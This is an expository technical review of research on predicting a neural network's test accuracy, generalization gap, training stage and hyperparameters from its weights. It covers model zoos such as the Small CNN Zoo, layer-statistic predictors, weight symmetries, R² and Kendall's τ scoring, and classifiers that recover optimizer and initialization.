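# Predicting a neural network's accuracy, generalization and training settings from its weights

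## What is being predicted, and how a prediction is scored

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training algorithm compares the network's outputs with the right answers on a collection of examples and adjusts the weights, often many thousands of times, to reduce the errors. Anyone who has the weights and the network's layout can run the network, but it is much less obvious whether they can also tell from the weights how good the network is or how it was trained. Researchers study this by training a second model, called a meta-model, to estimate a property of the first network (the input network) from its weights.

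This work took shape in three papers from early 2020. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (Unterthiner, Keysers et al., 2020) estimated the accuracy of small image classifiers. *Classifying the classifier* (Eilertsen, Jönsson et al., 2020) predicted training settings from weights. *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (Martin, Peng and Mahoney, 2020) looked for signs of quality in the weight matrices of hundreds of public models. Such research now belongs to the field of weight-space learning, which *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang et al., 2026) divides into understanding (the geometry and symmetries of weights), representation (compact descriptions computed from weights) and generation (models that produce weights for other networks). The survey places property prediction under representation, as its most direct use. The organisers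 of a Weight Space Learning workshop in April 2025 listed test performance and generalization error among the properties to infer from weights. Bouritsas, Dravid and colleagues (2026) have scheduled another workshop, *Neural Network Artifacts as a New Data Modality*, for 13 December 2026.

### From settings to weights to accuracy

The plainest kind of network is the multilayer perceptron, a stack of layers of neurons. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a weight matrix, adds a vector of biases, and applies a fixed function, the activation, to every entry of the result. In the notation of Ma, Dayan and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Graph Metanetworks*, layer ℓ computes

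a^(ℓ) = σ(W^(ℓ) a^(ℓ−1) + b^(ℓ)),

where a^(0) is the input, W^(ℓ) the weight matrix, b^(ℓ) the biases and σ the activation. (The network's output is the last layer's value before σ.) A common activation is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Convolutional networks, the usual choice for images in the early studies, slide small filters across the picture, but their filters and biases flatten into a list just as well. "Weights" here means the whole list, biases included.

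Before training starts, somebody has to choose an optimizer (the rule that turns errors into updates), a learning rate (the size of the updates), a scheme for the random starting values, and so on. These choices are the hyperparameters, λ. Writing S for the training set and A for the learning procedure, Unterthiner and colleagues put the whole process in one line:

W = A(S, λ).

A is also partly random. The starting weights and the order of the examples depend on a random seed, so the same S and λ can yield different weights.

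The next step, from weights to accuracy, is deterministic. Let P be the distribution from which the examples come and h(X; W) the network's answer to an input X. The expected accuracy, Acc_P(W), is the probability that h(X; W) equals the correct label Y for a fresh pair (X, Y) from P. With P fixed, this accuracy depends only on W. We can't write the function down because we don't know P, but we can approximate it from examples. Unterthiner and colleagues trained many networks under different λ, measured the test accuracy T of each on held-out images, and fitted a predictor to the pairs (W, T) by minimizing its mean squared error.

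The predictor never receives an image, but the data still affect it through the measured accuracies and through the training that shaped W. P has to stay fixed because no function of the weights alone can give accuracy on arbitrary data. If someone swaps the labels "cat" and "dog" in the test set, a good classifier gets nearly all the cats and dogs wrong, even though its weights have not changed.

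A second restriction is that Unterthiner and colleagues compare predictions with the true values only on weights that training produces, which are a tiny fraction of all possible weights. This makes the problem much easier, but it leaves open how a predictor solves it. A predictor could in principle infer what the network computes, or it could just recognise patterns that successful training runs tend to leave in the weights.

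### Why not just run the test set?

Measuring a network's accuracy on held-out data is usually better than predicting it from the weights. Unterthiner and colleagues concede that such a measurement would be a very strong baseline, and they call accuracy prediction an indirect goal. They want insight into training. If a few simple features of the weights track accuracy across thousands of networks, then training has left a regularity in the weights that researchers can try to explain.

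Saving computation is a weaker reason to predict accuracy from weights. Reading the weights can take less computation than running a test set through the network, and could give a warning that stops a failing run early. But fitting the predictor first requires training thousands of networks, so it saves computation only if it is reused heavily. The case for prediction is stronger when the target is future accuracy, because a test set can measure only a network's current accuracy. *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (2026), for example, considers how to predict final accuracy from a half-trained network.

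Martin and colleagues consider someone who downloads a pretrained model without its training data, test data or hyperparameters. Such gaps are common on Hugging Face, the largest public repository, where fewer than 15% of models have a reported accuracy and over 60% have no model card (the standard description page), according to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025). If the record of the training settings is lost, a test set can't recover it, and the weights may be the best evidence left. Eilertsen and colleagues point out that publishing weights may also leak a training setup that the owner meant to keep private.

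### Different weights, same function

Many different lists of weights compute exactly the same function. A network with one input x, two hidden ReLU neurons and one output with no bias is enough to show this. Each hidden neuron has an incoming weight, a bias and an outgoing weight.

| Version | Incoming weights | Biases | Outgoing weights | Output at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, −1 | −1, 4 | 3, 0.5 | 10 |
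| Neurons swapped | −1, 2 | 4, −1 | 0.5, 3 | 10 |
| First neuron rescaled by 10 | 20, −1 | −10, 4 | 0.3, 0.5 | 10 |

For x = 2, the first neuron in the original network computes 2 · 2 − 1 = 3 and contributes 3 · 3 = 9 to the output. The second computes −2 + 4 = 2 and contributes 1. Swapping the neurons, along with their weights and biases, only changes the order of the sum, so the output stays the same (permutation symmetry). In the last row, the first neuron's incoming weight and bias are ten times larger, so it computes 30, but its outgoing weight is ten times smaller, so it still contributes 9 (scale symmetry). Both symmetries hold for every x.

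Permutation symmetry holds for any activation function, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes. Scale symmetry requires an activation function σ that satisfies σ(cz) = cσ(z) for every positive c, which ReLU does but sigmoid and tanh do not. Tanh has a smaller symmetry, in which flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists all three symmetries.

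A layer of n neurons has n! equivalent orderings, so a network with three hidden layers of 16 has about 9 × 10^39 equivalent versions before any rescaling. This redundancy makes the distance between two networks' weights a poor measure of how differently they behave. The original and swapped networks above compute the same function, but as lists of six numbers they lie about 9 units apart. Changing the original's first outgoing weight from 3 to −3 moves it only 6 units, but its output at x = 2 drops from 10 to −8. Eilertsen and colleagues therefore gave up on direct distances and trained classifiers instead. One can also build the symmetries into the meta-model to make it invariant, meaning that it gives equivalent weights the same prediction.

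Simple summaries of a layer's weights, such as the mean, variance and percentiles, do not depend on the order of the neurons, but they do depend on scale. In the table, the rescaling changes the mean incoming weight from 0.5 to 9.5.

### Four targets

Test accuracy is the share of unseen examples from P that the network classifies correctly. The generalization gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy, so a network that gets 100% on its training set and 93% on new examples has a gap of 7 percentage points. A network that guesses at random on both sets has a gap of about zero, so a small gap doesn't show that a network is accurate. Training stage is how far the run had gone when the weights were saved, usually counted in epochs, or passes through the training set. The last target is the hyperparameters, a term Eilertsen and colleagues use broadly to include the choice of dataset and architecture.

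Accuracy and the generalization gap depend only on the function the network computes and on the data. Training stage and hyperparameters describe how the network was trained, and two networks that compute the same function can have been trained differently. Sometimes this difference is visible in the weights. For example, suppose a network f(x) = uvx, with two weights u and v, has to learn f(x) = x. Any pair with uv = 1 is a perfect solution. Under gradient flow, an idealized form of training with infinitely small steps, u² − v² never changes. A run that starts at u = v = 0.5 therefore ends at u = v = 1, while a run that starts at u = 2, v = 0 keeps u² − v² = 4 and ends near u = 2.06, v = 0.49. Both trained networks compute the same function, but their weights show which run started with u and v unequal.

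Zhao and colleagues describe the general version for networks with ReLU-like activations. For each hidden neuron, gradient flow preserves the difference between the squared size of its incoming weights and that of its outgoing weights. Real training takes finite steps and often uses weight decay, which deliberately shrinks the weights, so the final weights reflect the starting difference less exactly. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) gives an example of a two-layer linear network with four independent continuous symmetries but only three independent conserved quantities, so each symmetry doesn't always add a separate conserved quantity.

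Ma and colleagues ask for meta-models to be invariant when the target depends only on the network's function. If the target is the initialization scheme, a meta-model that ignores scale may discard relevant evidence. Ignoring the order of the neurons seems harmless for either kind of target, because the usual initialization schemes treat all neurons in a layer alike, so their order carries no information about the settings.

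In practice the targets are correlated. Accuracy tends to rise during training, and some optimizers do better than others on a given task, so a meta-model can estimate accuracy fairly well by recognising from the weights how long a network was trained and with which optimizer. A high score doesn't show whether the meta-model did this or detected accuracy more directly.

### Model zoos

Fitting and testing a meta-model requires many networks whose properties are known. A model zoo is a systematically generated collection of networks with recorded settings, weights and results. Some zoos also keep checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Eilertsen and colleagues trained 16,000 networks and saved each at 20 points, for a total of 320,000 checkpoints. Unterthiner and colleagues released about 120,000 small convolutional networks.

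The meaning of a prediction score depends on how the networks in the zoo differ. In one existing zoo of ResNet-18 networks (a standard image architecture), the networks differ only in random seed, and *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) objects that predicting a property there amounts to predicting seed noise. Repeated seeds cause a different problem in a zoo that does vary the settings. Unterthiner and colleagues looked at an earlier collection with three seeds per setting and found that the generalization gap varied far less between seeds (a variance of about 10⁻⁵) than across the whole collection (about 10⁻³). If networks that differ only in seed fall on both sides of the split between training and test networks, a meta-model can score well on a test network by remembering its counterpart in the training set. To avoid this, they used one seed per setting. Checkpoints from a single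 run can cause the same problem.

### R² and Kendall's τ

For a numerical target such as accuracy, the usual score is R². With true values T, predictions F and mean true value M,

R² = 1 − Σ(T − F)² / Σ(T − M)².

R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the mean, and negative for anything worse. Because it measures error relative to the spread of accuracies in the zoo, the same error can give a high R² in one zoo and a low R² in another. For example, a typical (root-mean-square) error of 2 percentage points gives an R² of 0.98 when the accuracies have a standard deviation of 14 points, but an R² of 0 when the standard deviation is 2 points.

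Failed runs also inflate R², and both of the big 2020 zoos contain many of them. Suppose half the networks in a zoo never learned and have 10% accuracy, while the other half average 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points. A predictor that answers 10% for every failed network and 50% for the rest gets an R² of 0.97, even though it can't distinguish better from worse among the networks that learned.

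Kendall's τ scores only the ranking. Take every pair of networks, count the pairs that the predictor puts in the right order, subtract the pairs in the wrong order, and divide by the number of pairs. (Ties need a small correction.) Here are five invented networks, with accuracies in percent:

| Network | True accuracy | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 52 | 31 |
| B | 61 | 38 |
| C | 68 | 36 |
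| D | 74 | 47 |
| E | 80 | 45 |

Five networks make ten pairs. The predictor gets two pairs wrong, ranking B above C and D above E, and gets the other eight right, so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. A perfect ranking has a τ of 1, a fully reversed ranking has a τ of −1, and random guesses average 0.

The predicted values are between 21 and 35 points too low, and R² is about −7.2. This would be expected when a predictor is fitted on networks for a hard dataset and applied to networks for an easy one. Its predictions are too low, but they may still rank the networks correctly. Unterthiner and colleagues use τ for such transfers. However, τ gives a pair of networks half a point apart the same weight as a pair 40 points apart, and here too the score is raised by pairs of one dead and one live network, which are easy to order.

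Neither score suits a target that comes in categories, such as the optimizer. For these targets, the score is the share of correct predictions, compared with the share expected from guessing, which is 33% with three equally common optimizers.

### Kinds of evidence

Most results come from model zoos that researchers train themselves. The researchers set every hyperparameter, so they know each network's true settings, but Han and colleagues note that most methods have been tested only on small and medium-sized networks. Ablations remove or scramble part of the weights to find out which signals a predictor uses. Transfer tests apply a trained predictor to networks whose datasets, architectures or widths were not in its training data. Theoretical work provides bounds on the generalization gap and conditions under which a meta-model fitted on narrow networks will also work on wide ones. Studies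 of public models cover the networks people actually use, but with less control. Nobody assigned the settings at random, and a good public model may differ from a bad one in size, data and developer all at once.

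## Predicting test accuracy from layer statistics in small image classifiers

Unterthiner and colleagues trained about 120,000 small convolutional networks with the same architecture, varying only the images and the training settings, to find out how well simple statistics of the weights predict accuracy. They named the collection the Small CNN Zoo.

### The Small CNN Zoo

Every network in the zoo has three convolutional layers of 16 filters each. The network then averages each filter's output over the whole image, and a final fully connected layer turns the 16 averages into scores for ten classes. With filters of 3 × 3 pixels, the count works out like this:

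| Layer | Weights | Biases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 3 · 3 · 1 · 16 = 144 | 16 | 160 |
| Convolution 2 | 3 · 3 · 16 · 16 = 2,304 | 16 | 2,320 |
| Convolution 3 | 3 · 3 · 16 · 16 = 2,304 | 16 | 2,320 |
| Final layer | 16 · 10 = 160 | 10 | 170 |
| Whole network | 4,912 | 58 | 4,970 |

The four datasets are MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothes), CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) and SVHN (house numbers). Unterthiner and colleagues converted the last two to grayscale so that the same network could take all four. The classifiers are weak, and the best one gets only 56% on CIFAR-10. The smallest convolutional networks that the team knew of with over 90% accuracy on it had about 200 times as many weights and took colour images.

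For each dataset they drew 30,000 random combinations of settings:

| Setting | Range |
|---|---|
| Optimizer | plain SGD, Adam or RMSProp |
| Learning rate | 0.0005 to 0.05 (log-uniform) |
| Weight decay | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻² (log-uniform) |
| Dropout rate | 0 to 0.7 |
| Variance of the starting weights | 0.001 to 0.5 (log-uniform) |
| Type of initialization | Xavier normal, He normal, orthogonal, normal or truncated normal |
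| Activation | ReLU or tanh |
| Share of the training images used | 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% |

Log-uniform means that the logarithm is spread evenly, so a learning rate between 0.0005 and 0.005 is as likely as one between 0.005 and 0.05. Dropout switches off a random share of a layer's outputs at each training step. All biases start at zero.

Unterthiner and colleagues trained each combination with one random seed for 86 epochs, whether or not the network had converged or learned anything, because they wanted regularities that hold for networks in general and not just for finished ones. They excluded only the runs that broke down numerically, for instance through infinite gradients, which removed between 1 and 13 networks per dataset. They kept the runs that failed to learn, which matters a great deal for interpreting the results.

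### From 4,970 weights to 56 numbers

The method summarizes each layer's weights and biases separately with seven statistics: the mean, variance, minimum, 25th percentile, median, 75th percentile and maximum. With four layers, this gives 7 × 2 × 4 = 56 numbers per network.

Suppose a toy layer has three neurons with three inputs each. The incoming weights are (0.2, −0.3, 0.7) for the first neuron, (0, 0.1, −0.4) for the second and (0.4, 0, 0.2) for the third, and the biases are −0.2, 0.1 and 0.4. From lowest to highest, the nine weights are −0.4, −0.3, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7. They add up to 0.9, so their mean is 0.1, and their average squared distance from the mean is 0.10. The median is the fifth value, 0.1, and the 25th and 75th percentiles are the third and seventh values, 0 and 0.2. There are only three biases, so their 25th percentile is halfway between the lowest and the middle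 one, at −0.05.

| | Mean | Variance | Min | 25% | Median | 75% | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.1 | 0.10 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Biases | 0.1 | 0.06 | −0.2 | −0.05 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 |

These 14 numbers don't depend on which weight connects which neurons. Shuffling the nine weights at random would usually ruin what the layer computes but leave the table unchanged. In *When Can a Rewiring Control Test LLM Weight Readers?*, Kumar and Najan (2026) made a similar edit to 60 trained CIFAR-10 classifiers from another zoo, rearranging the columns of the final weight matrix so that each hidden neuron fed the outputs through another neuron's weights. All the layer statistics stayed exactly the same, but accuracy changed by at least half a percentage point in 49 of the 60 networks. A predictor that uses only layer statistics must give the original and the rewired network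 the same score, so it can succeed only because training doesn't produce arbitrary arrangements of weights.

### Three predictors

Unterthiner and colleagues fitted three kinds of predictor. The simplest is a logit-linear model, which multiplies each input xᵢ by a learned coefficient θᵢ, adds everything up, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

F(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + b)).

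Gradient-boosted trees are more flexible. A decision tree sorts networks with yes-or-no questions about single inputs (for example, whether the variance of the last layer's weights is above 0.3) and assigns the same number to all networks that land in the same leaf. The first tree makes a rough prediction, each later tree predicts part of the remaining error, and the final prediction is the sum of all the trees' outputs. The third predictor is a fully connected neural network with ReLU activations.

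In each of the four collections, the team used 15,000 networks for fitting and the rest for testing. For each predictor and type of input, they tried 1,000 configurations and chose the best by cross-validation within the fitting half. They then evaluated it on the test half only once, so the scores do not come from repeated tries on the test networks.

### The scores

Boosted trees matched or beat the fully connected network in most cases. Their R² scores on the test networks were:

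| Input to the boosted trees | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 layer statistics | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| All 4,970 raw weights | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.970 | 0.971 |
| 8 norms (one each for the weights and biases of a layer) | 0.981 | 0.983 | 0.960 | 0.971 |
| 7 statistics of the whole network | 0.953 | 0.955 | 0.914 | 0.908 |
| Hyperparameters | 0.918 | 0.924 | 0.934 | 0.935 |
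| Hyperparameters and all raw weights | 0.990 | 0.991 | 0.979 | 0.978 |
| Learning rate alone | 0.024 | 0.035 | 0.015 | 0.034 |

(A norm here is the square root of the sum of the squares, a measure of overall size.)

The squared errors in the paper imply that the accuracies have a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points on MNIST, 23 on Fashion-MNIST, 15 on SVHN and 12 on CIFAR-10. The typical error of the best predictor is then about 2.5 points on MNIST, 1.9 on Fashion-MNIST, 1.7 on SVHN and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. MNIST has both the highest R² (tied with Fashion-MNIST) and the largest errors because its accuracies vary the most.

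### Why fewer numbers work better

The 56 statistics are computed from the 4,970 weights, so they contain no information that the weights lack. They must predict accuracy better because a predictor can learn from them more easily. Unterthiner and colleagues suggest two reasons. Computing a percentile requires sorting, which neither trees nor a modest neural network can easily do, and a predictor with more inputs generally needs more examples. With 15,000 networks, there are about 270 examples per input for the statistics but only three for the raw weights.

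Permutation symmetry probably adds to the difficulty. A network's filters can come in any order, so weight number 1,000 might belong to an edge-detecting filter in one network and to something unrelated in the next. Layer statistics discard the order, so a predictor that uses them doesn't have to learn to ignore it.

In *Model Zoos*, Schürholt, Taskiran and colleagues (2022) report results that fit this explanation. They trained 50,360 networks in 27 zoos and predicted accuracy with linear models. Eight of the zoos vary the hyperparameters and use fresh random seeds, while eight others use the same hyperparameter grids but repeat the same ten seeds. Repeated seeds give many networks an identical starting point, so a given position in the weight list is more comparable across networks. With repeated seeds, the raw weights gave an R² between 0.62 and 0.84. With fresh seeds, R² fell to between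 −0.80 and 0.50, and in most of these zoos the predictions were worse than always predicting the mean. The layer statistics gave an R² between 0.69 and 0.91 with either kind of seed.

Those scores also fit a 2020 finding that linear models do much worse than trees even on the 56 statistics. On CIFAR-10 the logit-linear model got an R² of 0.727, against 0.984 for the trees and 0.980 for the neural network. On MNIST the gap was smaller, 0.920 against 0.993 for the trees. A linear model has to treat a higher value of each statistic as always better or always worse. If accurate networks have weights that are neither too small nor too large, a single coefficient can't express that. The model also can't make the effect of one statistic depend on another, although a variance of 0.3 in the last layer presumably means something different in a network that started at 0.001 than in one that started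 at 0.5. Trees can handle both cases with a few splits, but nobody has shown that they actually found these relationships. Unterthiner and colleagues looked for simple rules with several standard feature-selection methods and found no clear signal, though they noticed by eye that the range of the biases often goes along with accuracy.

### Do the weights add anything to the hyperparameters?

The hyperparameters alone predict accuracy with an R² of 0.918 to 0.935, but no single one is enough, including the learning rate. A predictor could therefore reach an R² above 0.9 just by inferring these settings from the weights.

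But it could hardly reach an R² of 0.984. On CIFAR-10, the hyperparameters leave 6.6% of the variance unexplained, while the layer statistics leave 1.6%. Using layer statistics instead of hyperparameters reduces the typical error from about 3 points to 1.5 on CIFAR-10, and from about 8.5 to 2.5 on MNIST. Part of the reason may be random variation in training, which affects the weights but not the settings. It may also be that the link from settings to accuracy is harder to learn from 15,000 examples, in which case a better predictor or more data would narrow the gap. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it has no repeated runs with the same settings. The comparison may also slightly understate how well the hyperparameters predict accuracy, because the paper lists eight varied settings but describes the hyperparameter input as having seven.

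Adding the hyperparameters to the raw weights seems to improve the predictions slightly, although Unterthiner and colleagues write that it brings no improvement. In their table, the R² on CIFAR-10 rises from 0.970 to 0.979, which removes almost a third of the remaining error, and it rises on the other three datasets too. So the trees did not extract everything about the settings from the raw weights. The 56 statistics still predict accuracy better than the combination on all four datasets.

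### What failed runs do to the score

Many of the 120,000 networks never learned. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the histograms of test accuracy peak at around 10%, the accuracy of random guessing among ten equally common classes. On SVHN, the peak is near 19%, the share of the most common digit, because many networks predicted that digit for every image.

In the earlier example of a zoo where half the networks failed, a predictor that only told the two groups apart got an R² of 0.97. The successful networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of 5 points. If it were 3 points, the variance within the groups would be 4.5 out of a total of 404.5, and R² would rise to 1 − 4.5 / 404.5 ≈ 0.99. The typical error would then be 2.1 points, within the range of the errors in the Small CNN Zoo.

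The real collections partly resemble this invented one. Among the CIFAR-10 networks trained with Adam or RMSProp, Unterthiner and colleagues found two well-separated groups, one with accuracy near chance and one with high accuracy. A single statistic of the final biases separates them perfectly. So layer statistics can detect failed networks, and this must account for a good part of the R².

Separating failed networks from successful ones doesn't fully explain the MNIST ranking scores. Most MNIST networks have an accuracy above 60%, so fewer than half failed. A predictor that only sorted the networks into these two groups would have a Kendall's τ of at most about 0.82, even after the correction for ties. The trees reach 0.92, so they must also be putting many of the successful networks in the right order.

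The 2020 study gives no separate score for successful networks, so it is unclear how accurate the predictions are for them. If the CIFAR-10 prediction error of 1.5 points held for these networks, R² would be about 0.96 with a standard deviation of 8 points in their accuracy, but only 0.75 with a standard deviation of 3. The true prediction error for successful networks is probably larger than 1.5 points, because failed networks are easy to predict and lower the average error.

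A later zoo offers a more direct test. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers (2024)* introduced some 126,000 checkpoints of small transformers (the architecture behind language models), half of them trained to recognise MNIST digits and half to sort AG News articles by topic. The settings vary much as in the Small CNN Zoo. Because the accuracies are heavily skewed, the evaluation repeats the scoring after removing networks below a threshold. A neural network that reads layer statistics got these values of τ:

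| Networks included | MNIST | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.881 | 0.841 |
| Above 20% accuracy | 0.872 | 0.839 |
| Above 40% | 0.868 | 0.812 |
| Above 60% | 0.860 | 0.813 |
| Above 80% | 0.856 | 0.812 |

The drop is only about 0.03 on either dataset. This is the best evidence that layer statistics can rank networks that did learn, at least when they come from widely varying settings. *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks (2026)* also reports its AG News scores at these thresholds.

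The evidence is weaker for networks that are nearly alike. *An Investigation of the Weight Space to Monitor the Training Progress (2020)* compared networks that differ only in their random seed, and found good accuracies across the whole range of weight means and standard deviations. Layer statistics do predict accuracy in the seed-only zoos of Schürholt and colleagues, with an R² between 0.91 and 0.99, but those data include checkpoints from throughout training, so the predictor mainly has to distinguish early networks from late ones. The final accuracies in most of these zoos vary by only about one point, and the same statistics predict the epoch about as well as they predict accuracy.

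Kumar and Najan ran a small re-test on fully trained networks with varied settings, 60 for MNIST and 60 for CIFAR-10. They fitted a linear model to layer norms, percentiles and singular values, and compared it with a baseline that knew only which activation function each network used. These are the average errors in percentage points:

| Predictor | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Always the mean | 1.3 | 12.2 |
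| Mean for the network's activation | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Layer statistics | 1.6 | 7.5 |

On CIFAR-10, the statistics improved predictions, but the activation function alone gave about three quarters of the improvement. On MNIST, where the networks all had similar accuracy, the statistics predicted accuracy worse than a constant did. For activation functions missing from the fitting data, they did worse than a constant on both datasets. A test with sixty networks and a linear model is much weaker than one with 15,000 networks and boosted trees, so these results don't refute the larger studies. Still, those studies would be easier to interpret if they included an activation-function baseline.

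### Training success more than generalization

The networks in the Small CNN Zoo show almost no overfitting. Test accuracy stays close to training accuracy even for networks trained on only a tenth of the training images, probably because a network of 4,970 weights is too small to memorize much. A predictor of test accuracy on this zoo is therefore equally a predictor of training accuracy. Unterthiner and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect the zoo to reveal more about why networks train than about why they generalize.

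In the model zoos of Schürholt and colleagues where hyperparameters vary, a linear model on layer statistics predicts accuracy better than it predicts the generalization gap, with an R² of 0.69 to 0.91 for accuracy and only 0.09 to 0.47 for the gap.

### Reading the weights early in training

Researchers were predicting a run's final accuracy from its early weights before the Small CNN Zoo. *A Case for Dataset Specific Profiling* (Ockerman, Wu and Stewart, 2022) credits the idea to Yamada and Morimura, whose 2016 predictions from early weights were more accurate than those of existing methods based on learning curves (the record of accuracy so far).

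Ockerman and colleagues computed the seven statistics for all 17 layers of a much larger image network, VGG16, after every epoch of training on photographs of leaves. Their data covered 35 configurations with 75 epochs each, and they kept four configurations for testing. Boosted trees predicted the final accuracy with a relative error of 0.201 from the first four epochs and 0.197 from all 75. They take the similarity of these errors as a sign that a few epochs are enough. The errors could equally be similar because the trees rely on something fixed, such as the optimizer, or because they give much the same prediction for every configuration. Four test configurations and no simple baseline are not enough to distinguish these explanations. A relative error of about a fifth is also large compared with the 1.5 to 2.5 points in the Small CNN Zoo.

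*Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* is a far more careful test from November 2026. It covers nine zoos and compares three inputs: the accuracy and loss so far, statistics of the weights, and both together. The practical task is to stop weak runs early without stopping the one that would have finished best. The score is the difference in final accuracy between the best network in the original population and the best survivor.

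In the six zoos of small convolutional networks, weight statistics bring almost nothing. Keeping whichever runs are ahead at the moment costs only half a percentage point, and no learned predictor improves on this by more than 0.13 points. The other three zoos contain larger networks of varying size, and the leader early on often loses later. The results there, with boosted trees predicting final accuracy, were:

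| How the runs are ranked | Accuracy lost (points) | Share of the true best runs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Current accuracy | 6.4 | 0.11 |
| Trees on accuracy and loss so far | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Trees on weight statistics | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Trees on both | 0.17 | 0.72 |

Most of the saving comes from learning how accuracy curves tend to continue, which doesn't require weights. Adding weight statistics saves another 0.34 points (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.51) and more than triples the share of the best runs that are kept.

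In one of these zoos, the networks differ mainly in width, and the trees trained on weight statistics pick out the best runs almost perfectly, with a share of 0.99. But the study points out that the trees may have learned which widths do well. Common initialization schemes give wider layers smaller starting weights, so the statistics could reveal the width. Anyone running such a search already knows the width of every network. Testing whether the weights add anything beyond that requires a comparison with a predictor that receives the configuration directly, which the study leaves to future work.

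Researchers have also applied the method to reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error. *Leveraging weights signals (2025)* feeds per-layer percentiles and other statistics of an agent's weights to a neural network that estimates how well the agent will generalize.

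## Recovering optimizer, initialization, learning rate and training stage

An accuracy predictor may work partly by inferring a network's training settings from its weights. Several studies have directly tested how well a meta-model can recover these settings. Initialization, activation function and optimizer are fairly easy to recover, but learning rate and training stage are much harder, partly because different settings can produce the same weights.

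### A zoo with twelve random settings

Eilertsen and colleagues chose the settings for each of their 16,000 image classifiers at random from this grid. The last column gives the accuracy of random guessing when all options are equally common.

| Setting | Options | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN, STL-10 | 20% |
| Initialization | constant, normal, Glorot uniform, Glorot normal | 25% |
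| Activation | ReLU, ELU, sigmoid, tanh | 25% |
| Batch size | 32, 64, 128, 256 | 25% |
| Optimizer | Adam, RMSProp, SGD with momentum | 33% |
| Filter size | 3, 5, 7 | 33% |
| Convolutional layers | 3, 4, 5 | 33% |
| Fully connected layers | 3, 4, 5 | 33% |
| Width of convolutional layers | 16, 32, 48 | 33% |
| Width of fully connected layers | 64, 128, 192 | 33% |
| Augmentation (random changes to the training images) | off, on | 50% |
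| Learning rate | 0.0002 to 0.005 | – |

Constant initialization sets every weight to 0.1, and normal initialization draws weights with a standard deviation of 1. The two Glorot schemes (also called Xavier) use a smaller spread that depends on the layer's size. Biases always start at zero.

The architecture also varies among 13,000 of the networks, which have between about 20,000 and 390,000 weights. The other 3,000 share one architecture with 92,868 weights. Training lasted at least 20 epochs and then stopped according to rules based on validation accuracy, so the runs differ in length.

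Unlike Unterthiner and colleagues, this team removed failed runs before fitting any meta-model. A network had to reach 80% accuracy on MNIST, 50% on Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, or 25% on CIFAR-10 and STL-10. About 13,100 networks passed. This filter prevents meta-models from relying on recognising failed networks, but it also makes the settings correlated. For example, sigmoid networks with constant initialization fail most often, so a sigmoid activation in the remaining networks is evidence against constant initialization. The team trained its deep classifiers on equal numbers of examples of each option, but this doesn't remove correlations between two settings.

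### Statistics, whole networks and windows

The simpler of the two meta-models is a support vector machine (SVM). It treats each network as a point whose coordinates are summary statistics, and finds the boundary that separates two groups of points with the widest margin. To choose among four initialization schemes, the team fitted four SVMs, each separating one scheme from the rest.

The statistics are the mean, variance, skewness (a measure of asymmetry) and five percentiles. Eilertsen and colleagues computed them for both the weights and what they call weight gradients, which seem to be differences between neighbouring weights in the list, not gradients of the loss. The fixed architecture has 30 groups of weights, because a layer's filters or weight matrix, its biases and each type of batch-normalization parameter count separately. (Batch normalization rescales a layer's values during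 training and records running averages of them.) With 16 numbers per group, the SVM receives 30 × 16 = 480 features.

The other meta-model is a one-dimensional convolutional network. It slides small filters along the flattened weights, as it would along a sound recording. The version for whole networks has about 11 million weights of its own and was trained on the last four checkpoints of 1,758 networks.

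A second version receives only a window of 5,000 consecutive weights from a random position, so it can handle networks of any architecture. Its input does not specify which layers the window covers. The window holds about 5% of the weights in an average network, 25% in the smallest and just over 1% in the largest.

### What the classifiers recovered

Given the whole network, the deep classifier predicted dataset, augmentation, optimizer, activation and initialization, but not batch size, with what the paper calls "fairly high accuracy". The paper shows its accuracies only in charts, so the order of difficulty is more certain than the exact values. *Pre-training Meta-models for Interpretability* (Dordevic, 2023), a Cambridge dissertation, puts the accuracy for augmentation at around 80%, where guessing gives 50%.

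The linear SVM with 480 features came close to the deep classifier, especially on dataset, optimizer and activation. Simple layer statistics must therefore contain much of the information about the settings, as they do for accuracy. But linear SVMs did poorly on windows of weights, presumably because a window's statistics mix weights from unknown layers. The deep classifier did far better on windows, and its accuracy rose by about the same amount with each doubling of the window size between 100 and 20,000 weights.

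Initialization was the easiest setting to recognise from a window of weights, followed by activation and optimizer, and all three were generally easier to recognise than the dataset. When Eilertsen and colleagues fitted a linear model from settings to test accuracy, the same three settings had the largest influence on average, in the same order. An accuracy predictor that detects the most recognisable settings will therefore also detect the ones that most affect accuracy.

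Constant and normal initialization are extreme choices, while the two Glorot schemes have the same variance and differ only in distribution shape. A classifier that recognised the two extreme schemes would already score 75% on initialization, even if it guessed at random between the Glorot schemes.

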